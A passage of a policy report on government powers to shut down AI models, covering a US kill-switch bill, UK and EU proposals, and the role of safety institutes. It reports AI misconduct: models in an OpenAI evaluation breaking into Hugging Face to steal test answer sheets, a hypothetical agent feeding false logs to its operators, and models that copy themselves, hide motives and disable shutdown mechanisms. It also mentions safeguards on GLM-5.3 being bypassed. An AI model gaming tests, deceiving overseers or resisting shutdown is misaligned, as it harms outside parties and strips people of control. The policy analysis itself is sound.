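Opponents reply that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and that the safeguards that remain in the model are weak. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and gains if customers distrust open models. But Zhipu concedes that it cannot control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public.

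The two sides also disagree about how much harm has followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an argument from early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed a similar threshold, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. Then, in "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert largely stands by the argument but has become nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

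The rush of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because it could also come from defenders finding and reporting flaws. It came months after hosted models had gained the same skills, so open models cannot be its only cause. But the strain on responders suggests that defenders had not finished their work in the time they had. Developers could give defenders more time by offering a new model only as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights, instead of the twelve days Moonshot allowed.

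## American bills that would give the government a shutdown power

In June the Commerce Department relied on export law for the authority to order a cut-off. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, Rozenshtein concluded that Washington had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed standards, but none was law by early December 2026.

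The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has the most detailed public text of the proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency.

### Which companies would need a switch

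The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the system, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A company that offers its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. A lawyer named Bhargava told TechTarget that the revenue threshold was very high and that few companies could be expected to reach it.

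The revenue test could delay coverage of new models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the law treats each model as a separate technology, it could not cover Fable 5 before January 2027. Counting every version of Claude as one technology would avoid this delay. The Secretary could settle the question by rule, since the bill requires the department to update its definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

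The bill also leaves out some dangerous models. A distilled model might have much of the original's ability but cost far less than $100 million to train. A developer that only publishes its model's weights offers no hosted service, so it probably falls outside the bill.

Companies that meet the tests would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the whole system down. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. That is a long time to wait, because officials need to know what has happened to use the emergency power.

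### What would trigger an order

The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
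- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

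Only the second definition requires a minimum level of harm. An agent that ignored an instruction while scheduling repairs for a power company might meet the fourth definition even if nobody noticed any effect. The main limit on the Secretary would then be that any order must be proportionate.

The power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest, because the bill's text requires an incident that has already happened. Laboratory evidence that a new model could help someone make a virus would not be enough. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors describe it as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) refers to models the government considers too dangerous.

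### How an order would work

Suppose an agent built on a hosted model switches off its own monitoring at a bank on 1 March, and the developer finds out that day. The developer could wait until 16 March to tell the government. If the Secretary orders a shutdown on 17 March, the developer must preserve the weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means.

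The developer has 48 hours, until 19 March, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer also has until 16 May, 60 days after the order, to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

These rules improve on the June letter, which gave Anthropic no comparable timetable, but they protect only the developer. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, could not petition under the bill. The order also has no expiry date. The Secretary must explain the decision to Congress but has no deadline. Non-public information from the company would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

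The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules, such as failing to maintain a switch, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would total up to $7.3 billion over a year. A company earning more than that from a model could, in principle, pay the fine and still make money. It probably couldn't do this for long, because the Attorney General could ask a federal court to intervene.

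### The Hugging Face break-in

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which its models had carried out during a test of how well they could attack computer systems. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets for the test. OpenAI said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The models were therefore doing the kind of thing OpenAI had asked for, but to a real company that had not agreed to take part.

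The incident gave the bill much of its urgency. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes Lieu calling the bill a response to models that have "gone rogue and escaped" their guardrails. However, the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, and its terms do not fit the incident well.

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's evaluation was a structured test, so the break-in might not have qualified for a shutdown order, as TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the test stopped being controlled when the models reached Hugging Face.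 But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would still have a reasonable defence. It would also have a second defence, because the test involved an unreleased model and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

Exempting testing makes sense because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and they would test less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown. The exemption could still protect this work if it ended where the harm reaches an outside party. That change would matter beyond one case, since *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

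### Would the bill stop foreign attackers?

The triggers mostly cover models that act against instructions, but foreign attackers generally want a model that follows theirs. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude broadly did what a Chinese state-sponsored group told it to. Whether this would count as a loss of control depends on what "operator" means, and the bill doesn't define the term.

If the hackers were the operators, Claude was pursuing a goal its operators intended, and the fourth trigger would not apply. But the bill elsewhere refers to an "operator or user", which suggests that they are different people. An operator might be a company that builds a product on Claude, and someone with an ordinary account might be only a user. On that reading, neither the developer nor any operator intended the hackers' goal, so almost any successful jailbreak could be a loss of control. A court might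 hesitate to read the bill that broadly, because all its examples involve a system acting against instructions or evading control.

The harm trigger has the same ambiguity, and it takes effect late. The espionage campaign might never have met it, because the value of stolen secrets is hard to prove. An attack that shut down several hospitals could more easily reach 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but the order would come after the patients had died.

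The rule on suspending accounts is better suited to stopping misuse. A company would need the ability to suspend any account that it or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms. This covers hackers and could cover distillers. However, the rule only requires the company to have this ability, and the Secretary can order its use only after a covered incident. If an intelligence agency found a hostile group's account before then, officials would have to ask the company to close it. Most companies would probably agree, as they already ban such accounts.

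The bill adds little to non-proliferation. It sets no limits based on nationality or location, and the jailbreak that led to the June order would not have met the bill's triggers without an actual incident. Commerce would still need export controls or a new law to keep foreign users away from a dangerous model before anyone had misused it.

### California's plan

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety on 18 September. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order asked experts to consider a kill switch and independent audits of AI companies. It did not itself require a switch. Jason Goldman, one of the four advisers named in Governor of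 California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions they faced.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They would require developers of large systems to show that they can shut down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in Lieu's bill.

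The recommendations need legislation, and California lawmakers can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, a state order to stop a model could take it away from users everywhere.

California is also using existing law. In November, its attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents, including the one on Hugging Face. A lawsuit cannot stop an attack in progress, but the risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to stop one themselves.

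### Other proposals in Congress

Three more federal proposals would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, mainly concerns transparency, audits and incident reports, though the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* also lists an emergency authority. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start.

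Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

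| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | A covered incident has occurred | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Commerce Department regulator | The model is dangerous | Trahan published an outline of the revision in November |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | An advanced model lacks approval for release | Proposed |
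| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department regulator | The model is dangerous; the regulator could also limit how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic is revising it |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Awaiting a bill |

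Feldgoise and colleagues list two more bills that would require kill switches, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Thomas Kean in the House.

The proposals differ over when a court gets involved. Under Lieu's bill, the government issues an order first and the company can challenge it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a court before it could block anything. That protects a company better from a mistaken or vindictive order, but it could leave a dangerous model running until the court decides.

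Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its current term ends in early January. He argues that closed models are already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

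A dispute over state laws could hold up any of these bills. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. That would leave room for California's plan, but a company could then receive conflicting orders from two governments.

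### Whether an order could be carried out

Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that, under the current proposals, it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

Lieu's bill specifies who within the federal government can order a shutdown. It is less clear about what an order would stop, because its definition of an AI system includes both a model and a product that uses one. If a single customer's agent misbehaved, the Secretary could order a halt to that agent or to the model it shares with thousands of others. The bill also defines loss of control broadly, which makes it unclear when an order is justified.

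Other critics doubt that a switch would work against a capable system. Semafor points out that models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling shutdown mechanisms. An opinion piece in CyberScoop warns that the problem will not be simple to fix. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the whole effort as inspired by science fiction. These objections apply mainly to a model that escapes, since a foreign customer using a hosted model cannot stop the developer from closing the account.

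Colgan and colleagues concluded that if the developer's own controls failed, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system fast enough. Officials would first have to find the right building, then deal with backup power and untested legal authority. If private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time.

The Brown University team illustrates this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs so that its staff see nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot stop the agent because it has no control over the adapted version or the hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help either, because the firm would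 probably earn too little from the system to meet the $500 million threshold, and the Secretary would have no power over the data centre or the electricity company unless they also met the bill's tests.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. The criticism is fair for escaped agents, but less so for misuse of a hosted model, where the developer can act as soon as it receives an order. Even then, as DW points out, a federal switch would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven firms.

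### The Pentagon ruling and the case for a national holder

The Pentagon, meanwhile, has treated a company's control over its own model as a danger. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

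The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require Anthropic to keep the ability to suspend any account or shut Claude down. A general who depends on a model doesn't want a company to be able to shut it off. The bill provides for shutdowns on the government's orders, but a company could use the same technical capability on its own judgement, which is what the Pentagon fears. The bill has no exemption for military users and does not require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Pentagon before ordering a shutdown. The military could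 avoid the problem by running its own copy of the weights, though this would add some risk of theft.

There is still a good case for giving a national government the power to stop a model. A company is reluctant to lose revenue and may not know what intelligence agencies know about an attacker. A government can act on that knowledge even when the company refuses. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed Lieu's bill as a "commonsense safeguard". Officials already have a rough version of this power through export controls, so a law with defined triggers and a right of appeal could restrain them as well as the companies.

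The same Pentagon dispute is the strongest evidence against trusting a national government with a kill switch. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Officials with an emergency shutdown power could do much more damage to a company they disliked, and Lieu's broad loss-of-control trigger would make it easier for them to find a pretext. Requiring a court's approval first would reduce this danger but might be too slow against an attack that takes only hours. It would be better to let the government order an immediate shutdown that lapsed after a few days unless a court confirmed it.

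## Britain's rejected shutdown power and the role of AI safety institutes

A government can do much less to stop a model when the developer and its servers are abroad. Britain is in this position because it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Some MPs and peers still tried in 2026 to give ministers a shutdown power, but the government rejected it. Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 leading models but cannot stop any of them.

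### Sobel's amendment

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), as an addition to a bill that updates the country's cybersecurity rules. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

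The amendment would allow regulations giving a Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network. The failure would also have to be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

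These triggers suit deliberate misuse better than those in Ted Lieu's American bill. Suppose a criminal gang uses a hosted model to break into a water company's control system. The amendment covers "non-autonomous" uses of AI, so the minister could act even though the model did what the gang wanted, and could do so before anyone had died. Lieu's bill might make officials wait until the attack had done serious harm. Neither measure would let a government act on laboratory evidence alone.

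Data centre operators would have to install equipment to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to comply would be a criminal offence, and officials could then close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. Operators could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. The minister would have to report any order to Parliament within seven days, whereas Lieu's bill sets no deadline for explaining an order to Congress.

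The amendment says only that regulations "may" confer the powers, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted the amendment and never made the regulations.

### The refusal and the campaigners' case

Ministers seemed undecided at the start of September. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones had proposed emergency powers similar to Sobel's.

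The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). It argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would achieve little if the same systems remained available or were built elsewhere, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathised with the decision. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports his view that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and everyone who runs the infrastructure.

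The campaigners' best answer is that they asked for a more modest power. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. ControlAI likewise describes a power over data centres in the UK. Such a power could protect a British hospital in an emergency even if it did nothing to slow AI development abroad. The campaign continued after the refusal, and in October Richard Wainwright of Okta, a company that sells login security, called for the bill to include kill switches.

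### What a British order could reach

Suppose a British hospital and a foreign criminal gang both use a model that runs in Virginia, and the gang uses it to attack the hospital. A British minister with suitable powers could order the hospital to stop using the model and British internet carriers to block the developer's addresses. Neither step would affect the gang, because its requests never pass through Britain, but the hospital might lose a tool it needed to investigate the attack. Only the developer, its cloud provider or the American authorities could stop the gang from using the model.

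An American company may also run its model on servers in Britain, to give local customers faster answers or keep their data in the country. A minister could shut these servers down, but the company's routing software could send their requests to servers in Ireland or the United States. To keep Britons off the model, the minister would also have to block connections to the foreign servers, and some users would get around the block through a relay abroad.

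A British order would be most effective against a system that ran only in Britain. A gang might run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented British servers. No developer could withdraw that copy, but the data centre's operator could switch off the machines. The gang could start again in another country, but the interruption might give the hospital time to disconnect the affected systems.

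Sobel's wording might miss this case because it covers only AI systems made available to "a substantial number of individuals" in the UK or to providers of essential services, and a gang's private copy would be available to neither. Removing that test for systems on British servers would fix the problem. The government's objection is therefore convincing if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but much weaker if it is to stop a particular machine during an attack.

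Existing British law does not fill the gap. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by a law firm, explains that the Export Control Act 2002 could cover some AI software, but it mainly prevents sensitive technology from leaving the country and would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. The article also warns customers that hosting a model in Britain does not protect their access, because the company that owns the model can still turn it off remotely. Hosting in Britain would therefore give ministers some power to stop a model but would not let them keep it running.

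### The government's alternative

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was reluctant to introduce a dedicated AI law. He argued at the Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary data centres and because copyright law made training a leading model illegal. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought the copyright claim overstated English law, under which a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but is unlikely to commit a crime. Both obstacles apply only to building models in Britain, so they offer no protection against a model built elsewhere.

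On 12 October the government announced measures that did not include a kill switch. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists plans for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, better protection for essential services, and preparation for incidents involving AI agents. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to such incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

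A week later the government tabled its own amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith, a critic of the amendment, thinks it reaches much further. On Smith's reading, if an energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier", and officials could inspect it, require it to run tests and penalise it if it refused. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the amendment can grant broad powers for a modest purpose. The later regulations will determine how far those powers reach in practice.

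Inspection powers could give British testers a right of access they have lacked, but a foreign developer that found the inspections too burdensome might release its next model later in Britain than elsewhere. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

The bill was still going through Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

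### What the British institute did with Mythos

AISI grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. It recruited researchers from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, reports that when Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body it gave access to the model to assess its safety.

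Within a week, AISI published an evaluation warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI's tests use simulated networks, so applying the results to a real power station involves some guesswork. Even so, other governments got an assessment that came from neither the company selling the model nor a classified American process.

AISI's tests also found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. AISI publishes its testing methods through Inspect, its open-source evaluation platform, so outsiders can examine or reuse them.

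As CEPA notes, AISI cannot impose its decisions on companies or governments. If it found a dangerous flaw and the developer refused to fix it, AISI could publish a warning or tell ministers, but ministers have no general power to stop the model either.

AISI's access to proprietary models also depends on the US government. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the latest models, and that AISI had resumed testing by October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office says the new evaluations began "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". AISI can download and test open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro without permission, so its access is most secure for the models that nobody can switch off.

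### What CAISI may test

CAISI, the American institute, is closer to the developers and to a government department with real powers, but its own legal position is also weak. It can test open-weight models freely but needs the developer's agreement to test hosted ones. The June executive order kept testing voluntary, so CAISI cannot require a developer to submit a model or wait for its approval.

In practice a developer may find it hard to refuse, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June order. But the threat comes from the department, which does not have to follow CAISI's advice. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers thought well of the safeguards on the model that the department restricted.

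With the bills in Congress still pending, neither CAISI nor AISI can legally prevent a release.

### Four jobs an institute might do

Proposals to give safety institutes a larger role often combine jobs that need different powers and staff. An institute could test a model, advise on whether to cut it off, certify that access may resume, or order a shutdown.

| Job | Legal authority needed | Staff needed | Information needed |
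|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The developer's consent, or a law that compels access | Specialists in AI, hacking and biology | The model, preferably with its safeguards off as well as on, and details of how they work |
| Advising on a cut-off | Permission to share confidential findings with the decision-maker | Testers, intelligence analysts and incident responders, on call at all hours | Test results, evidence of misuse, what competing models can do, and who depends on the service |
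| Certifying that access may resume | A law or order that makes resumption depend on the finding | Testers and auditors | The cause of the problem, the repaired model and records of the incident |
| Ordering a cut-off | A law that sets triggers, penalties and a right of appeal | Lawyers, duty officers and inspectors | The advisers' findings, where the model runs, and who controls each switch |

AISI and CAISI already test AI models. Developers sometimes help by removing safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's underlying abilities if it refuses every request. AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 models required this. Testers also need to test models with their safeguards on, since an ordinary attacker will face them.

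Advice on a cut-off requires information beyond a test score. In the Fable 5 case, officials most needed to know whether other available models could do what Amazon's researchers had found. AISI already compares hosted and open-weight models, so it could answer that kind of question. But it might learn of an attack too late to do much to limit it. Muncaster quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks as saying that OpenAI took months to detect and disclose that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal.

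Current tests cannot support certifying a model as safe. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a repaired model to help with a cyberattack, and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the highest plausible success rate under a standard rule of thumb is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts might succeed about ten times. The attacker may also use a method the testers never tried, and the calculation would not apply to it.

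AISI has warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe (quoted in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). It could still certify a narrower claim, for example that a particular jailbreak now fails in nearly every attempt. Sobel's amendment would have required incident reports and measures to prevent a recurrence before a data centre could restart, but it did not name anyone to judge whether those measures were good enough. An institute could judge this if the legal test were whether the developer had fixed a particular fault.

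Ordering a shutdown is the job furthest from an institute's current work. It requires finding the servers, contacting the right operator at any hour, weighing the harm to hospitals that use the same model, and defending the decision in court. A skilled evaluator may be bad at all of these tasks. Lieu's bill and Sobel's amendment both leave the order to a minister or cabinet secretary.

### A treaty that would let institutes pause development

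Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes much more authority. Their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Developers who exceeded it would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

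The limit would be a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform during training. Governments can monitor computing more easily than ability because they can track the chips. But the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest limits anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Any limit would need regular revision as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing. Like the cost threshold in Lieu's bill, a computing limit could miss distilled models.

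The treaty's supporters also have to decide what happens when tests are inconclusive. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Under his approach, work on a model continues if the evidence is unclear. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed treaties of their own, think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety, so unclear evidence would stop the work. Because testing is still so immature, this choice could matter more than the exact computing limit.

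A pause in development could keep a dangerous ability from appearing at all, which cutting off a hosted model cannot do. But a pause would not stop an attacker from using a model that was already on sale, so the network would need a separate power to cut off access.

It would also need the consent of the countries where the main developers are based. The United States helped found the existing International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, along with Britain, the EU and seven other countries. China has since set up its own institute. But if the American government was recently unwilling even to let foreign institutes test its companies' latest models, it is unlikely to let them pause their development soon.

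### Should the tester hold the switch?

There is a reasonable case for giving an AI safety institute the power to order a cut-off. The institute has the technical staff, may already know the model, and could act without first explaining the evidence to a minister. If it were independent, it might also be less likely than a politician to use the power to punish a company over an unrelated dispute.

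The case against the power is that it could damage the testing. AISI's week-long evaluation of Mythos depended on Anthropic giving the institute a model that the public could not use. If a company expected a bad result to get its product shut down, it would have reason to show the testers less, involve its lawyers sooner and dispute every finding. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, attributes its success partly to its freedom to operate and the talented people it attracted. Some of those researchers might not want to spend their time preparing evidence for court.

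A law compelling access would reduce the dependence on goodwill, but it would work better in America than in Britain because American officials can enforce a demand against a company in California. British officials could fine the company or restrict its sales, but they would risk losing access to the model they wanted to examine. Even in America, inspectors with a legal right to see a model would learn more if its engineers volunteered their concerns.

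It therefore makes sense to keep the institutes as testers and advisers, and to leave the power to order a shutdown with an official who answers to a legislature and the courts. British aviation already has a similar division, with one body investigating accidents to prevent more of them and a separate regulator enforcing the rules. Dividing the roles would cause some delay in an emergency, when an attack may take only hours. An institute could avoid much of that delay by keeping an up-to-date file on each leading model, covering what it can do, which other models can do the same, and whom to call to shut it down.

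## Europe's attempt to escape a foreign switch

British ministers and MPs argued mainly about the power to stop a model, while the European Union has been more concerned with keeping American technology running if the US government wants it off. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a technology sovereignty package covering chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Nine days later, European users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's order.

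The order strengthened the package's supporters. Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called it further proof that Europe must be able to act on its own terms. European governments still disagreed about how much they would pay for that ability. The cost is likely to be high because Europe starts from a weak position. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the main law in the package, reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

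### Cutting off a service and compelling data

In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) distinguishes two American powers that European politicians tend to treat as one. The "kill switch" is the power to cut off a service. It rests on export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June, and on sanctions law, under which the Treasury can bar American firms from dealing with a named person or organisation. The "long arm" is the power to obtain data. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets American investigators make a provider hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. Intelligence agencies can also compel providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad.

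Suppose a Belgian hospital uses an American model to summarise patients' notes. If the US government ordered the provider to cut off service, the hospital would immediately lose the tool but keep the notes. It could prepare for this by having another model ready. The government could instead order the provider to hand over the notes. The tool would keep working, and a secrecy order might prevent the hospital from ever finding out. A backup model would not protect the notes, which are safe only if the provider cannot read them. Running a model on the hospital's own machines would reduce both risks, but few hospitals could afford to run a leading one.

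Microsoft disclosed in its report for the second half of 2025 that it had handed over a European business customer's content in response to a data demand. Such reports are incomplete because American law allows companies to publish the number of national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay.

### The International Criminal Court's email

The case that Europeans cite most often began in February 2025, when the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Press reports later said Khan had lost access to his email account, which Microsoft hosted for the court.

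Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. It later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court that it would lose all Microsoft services unless it cut Khan off. If that reporting is right, both the original testimony and the popular story that Microsoft simply switched off the prosecutor's email are misleading, because the court may have closed the account itself under that threat. The sanction on Khan had put the whole court's email at risk because the provider was American.

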